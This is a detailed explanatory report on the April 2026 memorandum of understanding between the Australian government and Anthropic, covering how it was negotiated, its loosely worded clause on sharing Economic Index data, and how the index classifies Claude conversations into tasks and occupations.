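# Anthropic's Economic Index and the Australian government: the data-sharing arrangement of April 2026

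## The April 2026 agreement and its background

On 1 April 2026 the Australian government and Anthropic, the American company behind the AI model Claude, signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) in Canberra. The MOU states what the two sides intend to do together on artificial intelligence and has no legal effect. Senator Tim Ayres, minister for industry and innovation and minister for science, signed for the Commonwealth, Australia's federal government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, signed for the company. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) represents the Commonwealth in the arrangement, according to the text it published as *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026).

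Amodei met Prime Minister Anthony Albanese the same day. A meeting request that DISR (2026) later released shows that Ayres's office had set aside twenty minutes for the meeting at Parliament House, and that Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, were due to attend. Capital Brief reported that Amodei was also due to speak that morning at a forum Anthropic was hosting in the building. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026) reported that he also met the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, in April.

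Anthropic announced that under the MOU it would share data from its Economic Index with the government, to help track how AI is spreading through the economy and affecting workers. It would start with natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The same announcement covered joint safety evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute and A$3 million in credits for four research institutions to use Claude. Jose, reporting for Reuters that day, led with the index data. *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, by the ministers Ayres and Charlton (2026), did not mention it. They wrote about investment, safety, skills and public services, and specifically welcomed Anthropic's commitment to follow the government's expectations of data centres. The public therefore learned of the promise to share data through Anthropic's account of the MOU. The MOU's own sentence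 on the index is looser.

Former staff of OpenAI, among them Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. Claude is its family of large language models, which answer questions and write text and computer code in response to typed requests. People use Claude through Anthropic's app, and businesses build it into their software. DISR's brief for ministers, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), lists Canva, Quantium and the Commonwealth Bank among the Australian organisations Anthropic works with. The company announced an office in Sydney three weeks before the signing.

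The Economic Index is Anthropic's ongoing study of what people do with Claude. The company samples anonymized conversations, sorts them by task and user location, and since February 2025 has published the results as reports and public datasets. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each transcript in the sample, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave the model, and whether the purpose was work, study or private life. The index covers only Claude, so it doesn't show what Australians do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

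### The National AI Plan

The MOU carries out a promise in DISR's *National AI Plan* (2025), which the government released on 2 December 2025. The plan sets three goals (capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits, and keep Australians safe) and groups nine actions under them, from building data centres to taking part in international rule-making. The government chose to rely on existing laws to manage AI's risks, and Australia had no AI-specific legislation when the MOU was signed.

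The promise takes up two sentences at the end of Action 3, "Attract investment", which suggests that the arrangements were meant to help bring in investment. The government said it was working towards "collaborative arrangements" with leading AI companies, foreign and Australian, to signal that it was willing to work with them, improve the country's AI capabilities and uphold Australian standards. DISR's page *About the arrangements* describes them as high-level and non-binding, with no financial commitments and no preference in government purchasing. Anthropic's was the first, and DISR has since announced a second, with Microsoft.

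In a short passage on measurement in the Plan, the government said it might draw on the Australian Bureau of Statistics, reports by Jobs and Skills Australia, and two National AI Centre publications to track adoption, skills and responsible practice. The passage does not mention AI companies, but its list of sources is expressly open-ended, so the government could add a company's data later.

The Plan does cite the Economic Index elsewhere, twice using its finding that Australia ranked third in the world in use of Claude, after adjusting for population, as a sign of how readily Australians take to AI. Quoting that figure required no agreement because Anthropic had already published it.

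### From first talks to signature

The dates of the negotiation come mostly from emails and briefs that departments released under freedom of information law, often with whole pages blacked out. Charlton met Anthropic in the United States on 11 August 2025. In November, a DISR deputy secretary wrote to the company under the subject line "Discussion on collaborative arrangement" (DISR 2026). The deputy secretary followed up a conversation from that week, mentioned another meeting the next day, and told Anthropic whom to contact about copyright. An adviser to Ayres also spoke with the company about the MOU that month, and sent it an embargoed copy of the Plan on the eve of its release. Anthropic was therefore already discussing an arrangement with the government before the public knew that the government wanted one.

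Other departments also saw drafts during 2025. On 3 February 2026 DISR emailed them what it called final drafts of MOUs with leading AI companies and gave them two days to object. In the email, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) released, DISR wrote that it had made only minor changes since the previous version, some to match a letter of authority from the Prime Minister.

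Three days later Charlton's office told Anthropic that the government had accepted the company's edits with two minor exceptions. The emails don't show which clauses Anthropic had edited. The office was also testing one addition, clause 5.3, on work with the public service. The following week it reported that the text had in-principle support across government but still needed formal approvals. The two sides had considered announcing the MOU at the AI summit in India later in February. Time was short, and both saw a risk that the news would be overlooked there, so Charlton's office suggested waiting for Amodei's visit to Canberra.

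Charlton and Amodei did meet in India, on 18 February, for an hour at a hotel in New Delhi. The brief for that meeting, DISR's *Bilateral* (2026), lists what Australia wanted:

- major investment that would add to the energy grid
- the commitments on grid costs and new power generation that Anthropic had made in the United States
- an explanation of the company's difficulties with Australian copyright law
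- a commitment to work with Australia on the safety of the most advanced models

The legible part of the brief contains nothing about the Economic Index or labour-market data.

The text of the MOU, apparently settled in February, was reopened in March because the government was about to publish its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, which covers matters such as energy, water and local jobs. Simon Writer, the acting deputy secretary who led for DISR, asked Anthropic for a meeting to discuss how the MOU could recognise the document. They met on the morning of 12 March, and DISR undertook to send Anthropic a draft of the Expectations. The next evening, in an email that DISR (2026) released, Writer sent Anthropic an updated MOU and a confidentiality deed. No legible passage connects the deed with index data. More exchanges followed on 20 and 24 March. The government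 published the Expectations on 23 March, and Writer sent a version of the MOU marked "Final" on 25 March. Clause 3.3 of the signed MOU, in which Anthropic undertakes to align its Australian operations with the Expectations, very probably resulted from these discussions.

The Economic Index barely comes up in this correspondence. The nearest thing to it is a dinner invitation that Anthropic sent Ayres and Charlton on 15 March for the 31st, offering to bring its chief economist in case they wanted to dig further into "some of the labor market impacts". Charlton's office replied that he most likely could not come. The correspondence is heavily redacted, so officials may have discussed the index at length in passages the public cannot read. It may also be that nobody thought the clause needed discussing, since it required no funding or legislation and most of the data was on the internet.

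DISR did raise the labour market with its ministers before the signing. The brief for 1 April notes Amodei's public view that AI could displace up to half of entry-level white-collar roles within one to five years. Officials set three aims for the meeting. The first listed was to encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia, and another was to stress the importance of managing AI's effects on the economy and society.

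### What the MOU covers

The MOU fills about two pages, under five headings:

1. *The social and economic importance of AI to Australia* is a preamble, in which the parties state a shared optimism about AI and Anthropic commits itself to upholding Australian laws and values.
2. *Tracking frontier AI progress and promoting safety* provides for technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests and monitors advanced models, and for research with Australian universities.
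3. *Harnessing productivity and addressing economic impacts* contains the clause on the Economic Index, followed by one on energy supply and one on the data centre Expectations.
4. *Promoting supply chain security* has a single clause, on forecasting the infrastructure that advanced AI will need in Australia and the region.
5. *Supporting a vibrant domestic ecosystem* covers startups, research, training for workers and small businesses, local access to Anthropic's infrastructure, and help with the public service's own plan for using AI.

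Apart from the preamble, the agreement has nine clauses on what the parties intend to do, and one of them covers the Economic Index. That clause is under the same heading as electricity transmission. DISR told ministers that it had tailored the areas of collaboration to shared interests and Anthropic's strengths, which may explain why one company's dataset has its own clause in a government document.

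Officials did not expect the MOU to do much by itself. DISR compared it to a "head agreement" under which departments might negotiate more detailed collaborations with Anthropic, for example on AI safety and AI use in the public service. Treasury (2026) called it an "umbrella" in a brief to Chalmers two days before the signing. The brief also shows that Treasury was already reading the public index. It described the index in one line, as a record of how people use Claude in different jurisdictions with an analysis of what this means for labour markets, and passed on some of the index's Australian figures.

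### The agencies involved

Six federal bodies are relevant to the data clause because they produce official figures that can be compared with the index or might use the index themselves.

- DISR makes national AI policy, negotiated the MOU and houses the AI Safety Institute.
- The National AI Centre, also inside DISR, helps businesses and non-profit organisations take up AI, and publishes a tracker of AI adoption.
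- Treasury advises the Treasurer on the economy and has a part in screening foreign investment, which could include a data centre project of Anthropic's.
- The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) monitors what AI is doing to Australian employment.
- Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) analyses labour-market trends and skills needs, and in August 2025 published a study of how generative AI may change occupations.
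- The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) is the national statistical agency and runs the Labour Force Survey.

The last three are already linked. DISR's *Spread the benefits*, the chapter of the National AI Plan on workers and services, tasks JSA with supplying evidence on how generative AI is reshaping job roles. In July 2026 DEWR's chief economist published *The AI and employment in Australia report*, a framework for monitoring AI's impact on the labour market. It builds on JSA's study and uses the ABS survey and JSA's index of online job vacancies.

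These bodies were not all equally involved in the MOU. DISR's email of 3 February 2026 went to two officials at DEWR and two at Treasury, as well as to the departments responsible for finance, home affairs, communications and infrastructure. None of the legible recipient addresses is at JSA or the ABS, though at least two names are redacted.

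## What was agreed about the data and how agencies planned to use it

Clause 3.1 of the MOU is the only sentence about the Economic Index that both sides signed. Read with the preamble in the text that DISR published, it means that the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts" by drawing on the index "to examine AI's productivity benefits" as well as AI's wider effects on the economy and society, above all in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The clause does not specify who would supply data, which agency would receive it, or whether it would go beyond what Anthropic already published.

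Other clauses are more definite than clause 3.1 about what Anthropic is to do. Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's data centre Expectations (3.3), "will also explore" a larger presence in the country (2.2) and "intends to take steps" so that local industry and researchers benefit from its infrastructure (5.2). The contrast is limited, because clauses 2.1 and 4.1, on safety exchanges and infrastructure forecasts, are worded as loosely as 3.1. DISR (2026) released an unsigned version of the MOU, late enough to include the clause on the Expectations, and its wording of 3.1 is identical to the signed text. The released papers contain no earlier version with a firmer promise.

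### How each side described it

Anthropic, the ministers and DISR each told the public about the MOU in their own words. Only Anthropic wrote of sharing data.

| Text | Words on the index | Who acts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 3.1 of the MOU | "Drawing on" the index | Both parties | Examine productivity benefits and wider economic and social impacts |
| Anthropic's announcement | "we will share" index data | Anthropic | Help track adoption, economic impacts and implications for workers |
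| Ayres and Charlton's media release | None | – | – |
| DISR's web summary | None by name | Anthropic | "Help study AI's economic impacts" |

Anthropic's sentence specifies who will give what to whom, while clause 3.1 specifies none of these. Anthropic also described the purpose differently, listing adoption first and workers last, whereas clause 3.1 starts with productivity and never mentions workers. The company wrote that it would "initially focus" on sectors "including" the four, so the list can grow, and it linked the data to a plan for AI education and training in the workforce.

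Anthropic's announcement is also firmer than the MOU on safety. Clause 2.1 provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as the AI Safety Institute, while Anthropic wrote that it would share its findings on model capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations. The company seems to have described the whole agreement as a set of commitments. Its sentence about data would be inaccurate as a paraphrase of clause 3.1, so it is best read as a public promise Anthropic made on the day of the signing.

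Ayres and Charlton came closest to mentioning data sharing when they wrote that the MOU "will track AI progress and promote safety". That phrase echoes the title of the MOU's safety section, so it concerns what advanced models can do and has little to do with AI's spread through the economy. DISR's summary covers the data-sharing clause in half a line, in a bullet that also mentions infrastructure needs and Australia's prospects as a regional hub. Elsewhere on the same page, DISR introduced Anthropic by noting that Australia ranks among the top countries for use of Claude per person, which is the kind of finding the index supplies.

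News outlets mostly followed Anthropic's account. iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government* described an MOU "to share its economic index data with the Australian government", and Reuters led with the same point. A reader of either would reasonably assume the signed text contains that promise.

### What it means that the MOU has no legal effect

The MOU's closing passage describes it as a statement of intent that "is not intended to have legal effect". Anthropic therefore has no legal obligation to send data, and departments have none to use it. The same passage adds that the MOU does not commit either party to future arrangements, so neither has agreed to negotiate about data. The government did not offer Anthropic anything in exchange, such as preference in grants or regulatory decisions.

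The passage allows the parties to set up separate arrangements for particular areas of work, which is what DISR and Treasury meant when they called the MOU a "head agreement" and an "umbrella". A commercial head agreement usually sets the main terms for later, more detailed contracts, but the MOU sets none for data. DISR also did not mention data in its examples of later arrangements (AI safety and AI use in the public service) or in its key messages for the meeting, in which it promised to turn intent into action "in key areas like investment, safety and research". Treasury (2026) did include "understanding economic and productivity impacts" among the areas that further arrangements could cover. The parties could make a data agreement under the MOU, but they would first have to agree to one and draft it.

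Anthropic has non-legal reasons to keep its promise, which it announced publicly in a country where it hopes to build data centres and sell to large companies and government agencies. A statistical agency that needs the same table every quarter for ten years would still want a firmer commitment.

### Three things "sharing" could mean

Anyone, including a Treasury analyst, can download the public dataset without a government agreement. Anthropic also runs a public dashboard, last updated on 26 June 2026, that shows use of Claude by place and occupation and whether people collaborate with the model or delegate to it. Using these public sources fully satisfies the words "drawing on", but whether it satisfies "we will share" is open to interpretation. If "we will share" means only that the Australian government can use the same dataset as everyone else, Anthropic's sentence of 1 April announced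 nothing new.

An agency might want a custom table for a question that the public files don't cover, such as how much of the Claude use connected with Western Australian mining is engineering and how much is paperwork. Anthropic would run the query on its own systems and send back counts or percentages. It has since worked this way in a pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Three outside research groups designed studies for Anthropic Insights, the company's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results themselves.

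Anthropic's reason for the pilot applies equally to governments. Outsiders can use the analyses that AI companies publish, but these "often answer the lab's questions, rather than their own". They can also use public collections of conversations, but these skew towards casual use. With a custom table, an Australian agency would choose the question, though Anthropic would still control the sample and the tool. A custom table is the smallest arrangement that would give the government something not already public.

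The most demanding version is a regular feed, in which Anthropic supplies the same table with the same definitions every month or quarter. If DEWR wanted to know whether Claude use for bookkeeping rises before job advertisements for bookkeepers fall, a single table would not be enough, however detailed, because it could not show which change came first. To supply a feed, Anthropic would have to keep its categories steady while its models and products changed, and warn the agency whenever a jump in the figures came from a change of method.

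Clause 3.1 allows all of these but requires only some use of the index. A department that only read the public reports would comply with it. Anthropic's announcement points towards a custom table. The index sorts conversations by task and location but not by industry, so an "initial focus" on agriculture or healthcare implies that somebody does extra work on the data. Anthropic could equally do that work and publish the results for everyone. The only hint of a feed is the word "track" in Anthropic's statement of purpose, since tracking takes more than one measurement. Neither Anthropic nor the government mentioned a timetable. The released papers document access only to published figures.

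### What a data agreement would have to settle

A working agreement would need at least five terms that the MOU doesn't contain.

The parties would have to list the data fields: the task, whether the user handed it over or worked through it with Claude, and whether the purpose was work or private. For the four priority sectors, they would also need a rule for assigning conversations to industries, because an accountant's question about depreciation would get the same task label whether it came from a bank or a mine.

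National figures are of limited use to Jobs and Skills Australia, which also advises on regional and remote labour markets. The agreement would have to specify whether Anthropic reports data by state, by capital city and the rest of the state, or by smaller areas.

**Privacy thresholds.** A threshold is the minimum number of conversations or users a figure must be based on before Anthropic will release it. Dividing the data into smaller regions makes it harder for figures to meet the threshold. If a hypothetical release contained 10,000 Australian conversations and 1 per cent concerned farming, there would be 100 farming conversations nationwide. The Northern Territory has about 1 per cent of Australia's population, so if its people used Claude for farming at the national rate, its farming figure would be based on one conversation. Any sensible threshold would exclude that figure. The government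 could ask for a larger sample, several months of pooled data or broader regions, but each option would sacrifice something analysts want.

The ABS publishes its labour force figures monthly, while Anthropic updates the index when it has a new edition ready. An agreement would have to fix the interval and the delay, and settle what happens to old figures when the method changes. This matters because sources give different ranks for Australia's Claude use. The National AI Plan puts it third in the world, Anthropic's release of 10 March 2026 fourth, and Treasury's brief of 30 March seventh. Quoted together, these ranks would seem to show a sharp fall.

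An agency that receives unpublished data needs to know whether it can publish the figures and whether Anthropic sees the text first. DISR withheld parts of the released papers because they contained information that a company had supplied in confidence or that concerned its business affairs. Agencies could withhold Index data supplied in confidence under the same exemptions, and the public could then not check a policy that relied on it. The confidentiality deed that DISR sent Anthropic in March could protect unpublished data, among other things, but the released papers include neither its text nor evidence that anyone signed it.

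### The agencies' plans on record

The documents contain purposes for the data, which vary slightly, but no visible plan for using it. The verb in the MOU is "examine". Officials wrote of "understanding" economic and productivity impacts in their brief to ministers, and DISR wrote of "measuring" them in a brief to the department's Secretary. Measuring is the most ambitious of the three because someone has to produce numbers, and officials did not say in the legible text who would do that. DISR blacked out everything under the heading "Next steps for collaboration" in the brief to the Secretary.

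DISR also released two pages headed "Anthropic AI MOU – Engagement Architecture", but withheld all of their content under section 47C of the Freedom of Information Act. That section covers deliberative material, such as the opinions and advice that officials exchange while making a decision. The paper was therefore probably a proposal about which parts of government would deal with Anthropic, and on what. It may well mention the Economic Index, but it seems more likely to concern safety because, according to DISR's public disclosure log, the department released it in response to a request for documents about the AI Safety Institute.

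Treasury, DEWR, Finance and Home Affairs were among the departments that received the final drafts on 3 February 2026. The copy of the email that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) released also has a legible address at the Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the government's use of technology. DISR asked for "redline objections", meaning changes that a department could not do without, and nothing in the legible text concerns the index, so the list of recipients does not show which agencies planned to use the data. DEWR and Treasury could have objected to clause 3.1, but it is not known whether either took an interest in it.

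Fewer agencies were involved by the time officials wrote the ministers' brief for 1 April. DISR recorded that it had consulted the Prime Minister's department, Finance, Home Affairs and several of its own units, including the National AI Centre and the AI Safety Institute. The list does not include Treasury or DEWR, the department that monitors AI's effect on employment. Home Affairs said it contributed points on national security. Officials entered "Nil" in the brief's standard field for "data referenced".

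The MOU names two possible partners. Under clause 5.1, work on startups, research, education and skills "could include collaborating with" the National AI Centre and the Future Skills Organisation, an industry-led body that advises on training for finance, technology and business jobs. The clause gives them no role in the data, but a connection is plausible. Anthropic wrote that it would develop AI education and training "as part of" its work with the index, and figures on what people in finance use Claude for could help a training body decide what to teach. This is an inference from two separate texts, and no released document describes such a project.

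The safety side of the MOU is better documented than the Economic Index. DISR released an agenda for an hour-long technical meeting with Anthropic, with fifteen minutes for model safety, evaluation and monitoring and another fifteen for reporting and government engagement. The questions were specific, such as how Anthropic tests for misuse and what it would report in a crisis affecting public safety. The released papers include no comparable agenda for the Economic Index.

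In an email of 12 February that DISR (2026) released, Anthropic offered to bring specialists to Canberra for briefings and roundtables on topics including "AI applications and adoption". Neither that offer nor the dinner invitation in March concerned the supply of data. Press coverage suggesting that the government was about to monitor jobs with Claude data comes from Anthropic's announcement, and no published plan from DEWR or JSA supports it.

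### Treasury's use of the index

Treasury had already cited the index in its brief of 30 March 2026 for the Treasurer's meeting with Amodei. Under the heading "Claude use in Australia", it reported that Australia ranked seventh among 116 countries. Australia's usage score was 4.11, meaning that its usage was roughly four times what its share of the working-age population would suggest. Treasury described this as similar to other advanced economies in Europe and North America. Australians most often asked for help with drafting emails, academic assignments and IT problems.

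These figures match the ones Anthropic had already published, so Treasury used the index without relying on the MOU. An acting director in Treasury's Labour Market, Environment, Industry and Infrastructure Division cleared the brief, so its labour market staff already knew about the index and had picked out what they thought a Treasurer needed.

Treasury took little from the index. The passage on it appears in the supplementary information, between a review of state regulation and a summary of Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. Treasury noted that the index analyses labour-market implications but did not report any of them. In that passage, it did not mention mining, farms, hospitals or banks, or suggest that the Treasurer ask Amodei for more detailed figures.

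Treasury also attached Anthropic's press release on the Sydney office, which gave the older ranking of fourth. Treasury did not explain why the two rankings differed, but they probably come from different editions of the index.

The government had earlier used the index in a similar way in the National AI Plan. It also did not use the index there to examine effects on workers, which Anthropic named as a purpose of sharing data.

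### After the signing

No agreement on index data between the government and Anthropic had come to light by early December 2026. Nor had any delivery of data to a department, parliamentary answer about such a delivery, or agency work plan that relied on the data. This is only limited evidence that no data was shared, because a department could receive a spreadsheet by email without telling anybody.

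Six of the more than 130 titles in DISR's disclosure log for 2026 name Anthropic. They concern meetings, briefs and correspondence, and none mentions the Economic Index or a data agreement. But the log covers only what people have asked for, and most of the requests about Anthropic were for documents from before or around the signing.

Jobs and Skills Australia (JSA) would be a natural user of the data. In April 2026 it published a consultation paper for its *2026-27 Work Plan* (2026), with six long-term programs of work. One covers the current labour market, including how workers move between occupations, and another models future skills needs. None of the six mentions Anthropic or its index. JSA also asked the public where gaps in evidence "most constrain good decisions", and a new source of data might help fill such gaps. The MOU was signed the same month, so JSA had little time to take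 account of it, and the final plan may differ.

An answer is most likely to emerge in Parliament. MacroBusiness' *AI eats the children* (2026) reported in October that a parliamentary inquiry was examining the AI industry, and that Anthropic had called for taxpayer support for workers affected by AI. That call raises questions about what Anthropic's own data show and what it has given the government. The inquiry's submissions and hearings may contain answers.

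Anthropic has been adding capacity for this kind of work. In June 2026 it advertised in Singapore for a regional research economist to study AI's economic impact with governments, universities and industry and to contribute to the Economic Index, as Mothership (2026) reported. The advertised salary was S$307,200 to S$331,200 a year. Anthropic described the research pilot in August and included a form for other researchers who want to work with the company. An Australian agency that wanted a custom table at the end of 2026 could therefore have pointed to a tested procedure, which it could not have done in April.

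### Microsoft, OpenAI and Singapore

Some commentators saw the data clause as the distinctive part of the deal. Neural Notes, a weekly column on AI in Australia, presented Anthropic's agreement as a bit different from what OpenAI and Microsoft had done earlier. Confirming that would require the data terms of the other agreements, if they have any. The deals also differ in kind. Ayres and Charlton described Anthropic's MOU as the first arrangement under the National AI Plan, so anything OpenAI and Microsoft had already agreed was outside the plan.

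Microsoft's later arrangement is a fairer comparison because it belongs to the same program. DISR describes these arrangements as not legally binding, so any data clause in Microsoft's would have the same weakness as clause 3.1. The Economic Index covers only Anthropic's products, so a government that wanted to track AI use as a whole would need similar figures from Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, reported in matching categories so that it could add them together.

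Singapore's agreement resembles Australia's more closely. Anthropic signed an MOU with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information on 14 October 2026 (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Co-founder Ben Mann signed for Anthropic. As in Australia's agreement, safety came first. The two sides are to exchange technical knowledge about evaluating models, setting standards for tests and responding to incidents. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, reported that the company had offered data from the Economic Index too, along with work on skills.

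Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt* listed joint research on AI adoption and its effects among the parties' plans. If the text of the Singapore agreement supports that account, the ministry has a part in the research itself, whereas Australia's clause has both parties draw on Anthropic's index without assigning the research to either.

In April, Anthropic compared the safety part of its Australian MOU with existing arrangements in the United States, Britain and Japan, but made no such comparison for the data. Six months later it offered the same data, and the same kind of skills work, to Singapore, a second government in the region. Index data may be becoming a standard part of the company's agreements with governments, which would make it less of a concession to Australia than the April coverage suggested. None of the accounts of the Singapore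 MOU specifies data fields, a timetable or a right to publish, so Australian officials could not copy those terms from them.

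## How the index turns Claude conversations into economic data

Anthropic would produce a custom table or a regular feed for Australia with the same process it uses for the public files. An invented conversation helps illustrate that process.

A bookkeeper in Brisbane does the accounts for a firm that repairs mining equipment. A customer is 45 days late paying A$8,400. She pastes the invoice details into Claude and asks for a polite but firm letter, then for a firmer one. She rewrites the last paragraph in her email program and sends the letter. The customer pays a week later.

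### Drawing the sample

For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer website and app, between 5 and 12 February. It also sampled its first-party API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude.

How the bookkeeper reaches Claude determines whether her letter can enter the data. If she has her own Free or Pro account, it can. If her employer pays for a Team account, it probably can't. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the first edition, left out the Team and Enterprise plans, and the January 2026 edition lists only Free, Pro and Max. If the letter came from an accounting package built on the API, it belongs to the API sample. But if the package reached Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex,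 the letter belongs to neither sample, because first-party traffic doesn't include those services, as PPC Land noted.

According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the January 2026 edition, the company infers the location of consumer conversations from users' IP addresses and reports it by country and, for many countries, by state or province. It reports API data only for the world as a whole. An Australian company's API requests therefore count towards the global totals, but nobody can identify them there as Australian.

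This is a serious gap for a government interested in work, because 74 per cent of API use in November 2025 was for work, against 46 per cent on Claude.ai, according to the January edition (Anthropic, 2026). Every Australian figure in that edition comes from Claude.ai.

Records also differ between the two streams. A Claude.ai record is a whole conversation, however long. An API record is one request and one response, which may come from the middle of a longer session, because nothing links API requests to earlier ones. The bookkeeper's two requests make one record on Claude.ai but could make two through the API.

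### Clio

Anthropic's staff study the sampled conversations with Clio, a tool that works in stages, instead of reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio* as a way to find patterns in millions of chats while keeping the chats private.

1. Clio extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic, its language or the number of turns. It can count turns directly, but a model has to read the conversation to describe its topic.
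2. It converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together, and groups neighbours into clusters.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad themes down to thousands of narrow ones.

The first stage would reduce the bookkeeper's conversation to something like "drafting a letter about an overdue invoice". The customer's name and the amount should be gone, because the model has instructions to leave out private information. Clio also discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, repeats the privacy instruction when it summarises clusters, and has a model check the summaries and remove any that still contain private details.

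Tamkin and colleagues defined private information broadly enough to cover a business with fifteen staff. Clio should therefore also remove any mention of the repair firm, which is the best clue that this letter was connected to mining. By design, this step removes some of the information about industries that the Australian government would most like to have.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics and checked whether it could recover those topics. It placed 94 per cent in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones, so this result may overstate Clio's accuracy. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. They offered no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is hard to give for a system that produces free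 text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), by researchers outside Anthropic, challenges Clio's privacy protections and examines how private information can be extracted from summaries like Clio's.

### Matching a conversation to a task

The clusters are based on whatever people talk about, so they are hard to compare with employment statistics. Anthropic therefore also matches conversations to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks.

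In the first edition, a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened each conversation with the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The word "possibly" makes this a broad test, so the bookkeeper's letter passes easily, as would many other conversations.

Claude then had to match each conversation to one of the catalogue's 19,530 task statements, which were too many for it to read at once. Handa and colleagues had Claude sort them into a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top and 474 narrower ones in the middle. For each conversation, Claude picked the best top category, then the best one beneath it, then a single task. They also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation, but the results were similar overall, so they kept to one.

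O*NET has no entry for a bookkeeper at a repair firm who chases a late payment. The nearest match is probably notifying customers of overdue accounts, a task listed under bill and account collectors. Claude could reasonably choose that, and the record would then point to a job the user doesn't hold. This follows from the method's design, because Claude is prompted to label the task the assistant performed, and nobody asks the user what she does for a living. Handa and colleagues gave the example of nutrition questions, some of which come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals.

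Task labels also don't show how big a job was. Anthropic gives the example of debugging, which might mean fixing one line or reworking an entire program. The catalogue is American, so an analyst in Canberra would have to convert the labels to Australian codes, which could add errors.

### From tasks to occupations, and what Anthropic withholds

Many tasks belong to more than one occupation. Handa and colleagues split the count evenly among those occupations, so a conversation matched to a task that four occupations share adds a quarter of a conversation to each. Small occupations get the same share as large ones because the split doesn't account for how many people work in each.

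Anthropic then totals the occupations within the 22 major groups of the US classification. Bookkeeping clerks and bill collectors both belong to "Office and Administrative Support", so confusing the two in the bookkeeper's record doesn't change the group's total. If Claude had chosen an accountant's task, her letter would have been counted under "Business and Financial Operations", making both groups' totals wrong.

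A task's share of use also depends on which conversations are counted in the total. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic put computer and mathematical tasks at 34 per cent of Claude.ai use in one chapter and 36 per cent in another. The most likely reason is that the 36 per cent figure excludes conversations without a usable task label, since the documentation defines an occupation group's share as a percentage of classified tasks.

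The index does not publish small counts. In the first edition, a task had to appear in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. The January 2026 edition added minimums of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a state or province. If only nine Queensland conversations concerned overdue accounts, the 15-conversation minimum would remove that task, including the bookkeeper's letter, from the state's figures. The letter would still count towards the world total.

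According to the documentation, "not_classified" covers both these withheld conversations and those that Claude could not label. A separate value, "none", means that no task applied. An analyst who finds no farming tasks listed for a state can't tell whether nobody there used Claude for them or only a few people did.

### Automation and augmentation

The same conversations get a second kind of label, for how the person worked with Claude. There are five modes in two classes. Automation means that the user hands a task over, and augmentation that the user works through it with Claude. The bookkeeper could produce any of the five in an ordinary week:

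- **Directive** (automation): she asks for the letter and takes what she gets.
- **Feedback loop** (automation): Claude writes a file for her accounting software, the software rejects it, and she pastes in each error message until it works.
- **Task iteration** (augmentation): she asks for a firmer tone, then a shorter ending.
- **Learning** (augmentation): she asks how interest on late payments works.
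- **Validation** (augmentation): she writes the letter herself and asks whether it is too harsh.

Claude picks the mode that appears most often in the conversation. In the first edition, it could also answer "None" and was instructed in the prompt to do so liberally.

Her actual conversation is already hard to classify. She asked for a draft and then for a firmer one, which is task iteration under the 2025 definitions because she was refining Claude's output. In the June 2026 report, however, Anthropic (2026) used a similar request to illustrate the feedback loop, which counts as automation: a user asks for an edit to an email and then wants it "more casual". Anthropic may have chosen the example loosely, but if the classifier follows it, ordinary requests for a change of tone have moved from task iteration to automation.

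The index doesn't capture edits people make after they leave the chat, such as rewriting a paragraph of Claude's response in an email program. Handa and colleagues acknowledged that people may make such edits, so the true share of augmentation could be higher than the 57 per cent they measured.

The definitions fit long tasks even less well. Suppose the bookkeeper asks Claude to reconcile a year of bank statements, leaves it to work alone for two hours, and then spends the afternoon checking every entry against the ledger. She is supervising closely, but the transcript contains only one instruction and a long output, so the label is directive, the purest form of automation. If she had typed her queries into the same session instead of marking up a printout, Claude might have labelled it task iteration. The label is even less informative in API data, because each record covers only one request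 from a session that may have contained hundreds.

The product people use affects how much automation the index measures. In Anthropic's June figures, a typical conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app or in Cowork, a tool for handing Claude longer pieces of work. For similar requests in Claude Code, a programming tool in which Claude can carry out many steps by itself, the typical session had a single human prompt. If users moved from the chat app or Cowork to Claude Code, the measured share of automation would rise even if they wanted the same articles and read them just as carefully.

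The labels capture some real delegation, since a person who asks once for a finished translation has delegated the translating. But they describe how people wrote to Claude, and are weak evidence of how much human work went into the result. The distinction between automated and augmentative use affects Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which counts automated use in full and augmentative use at half.

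### The measures added in January 2026

For the January 2026 edition, Claude answered questions about each transcript, and its answers produced nine new estimates. Anthropic groups these into five "primitives", its term for simple measures of how people use Claude.

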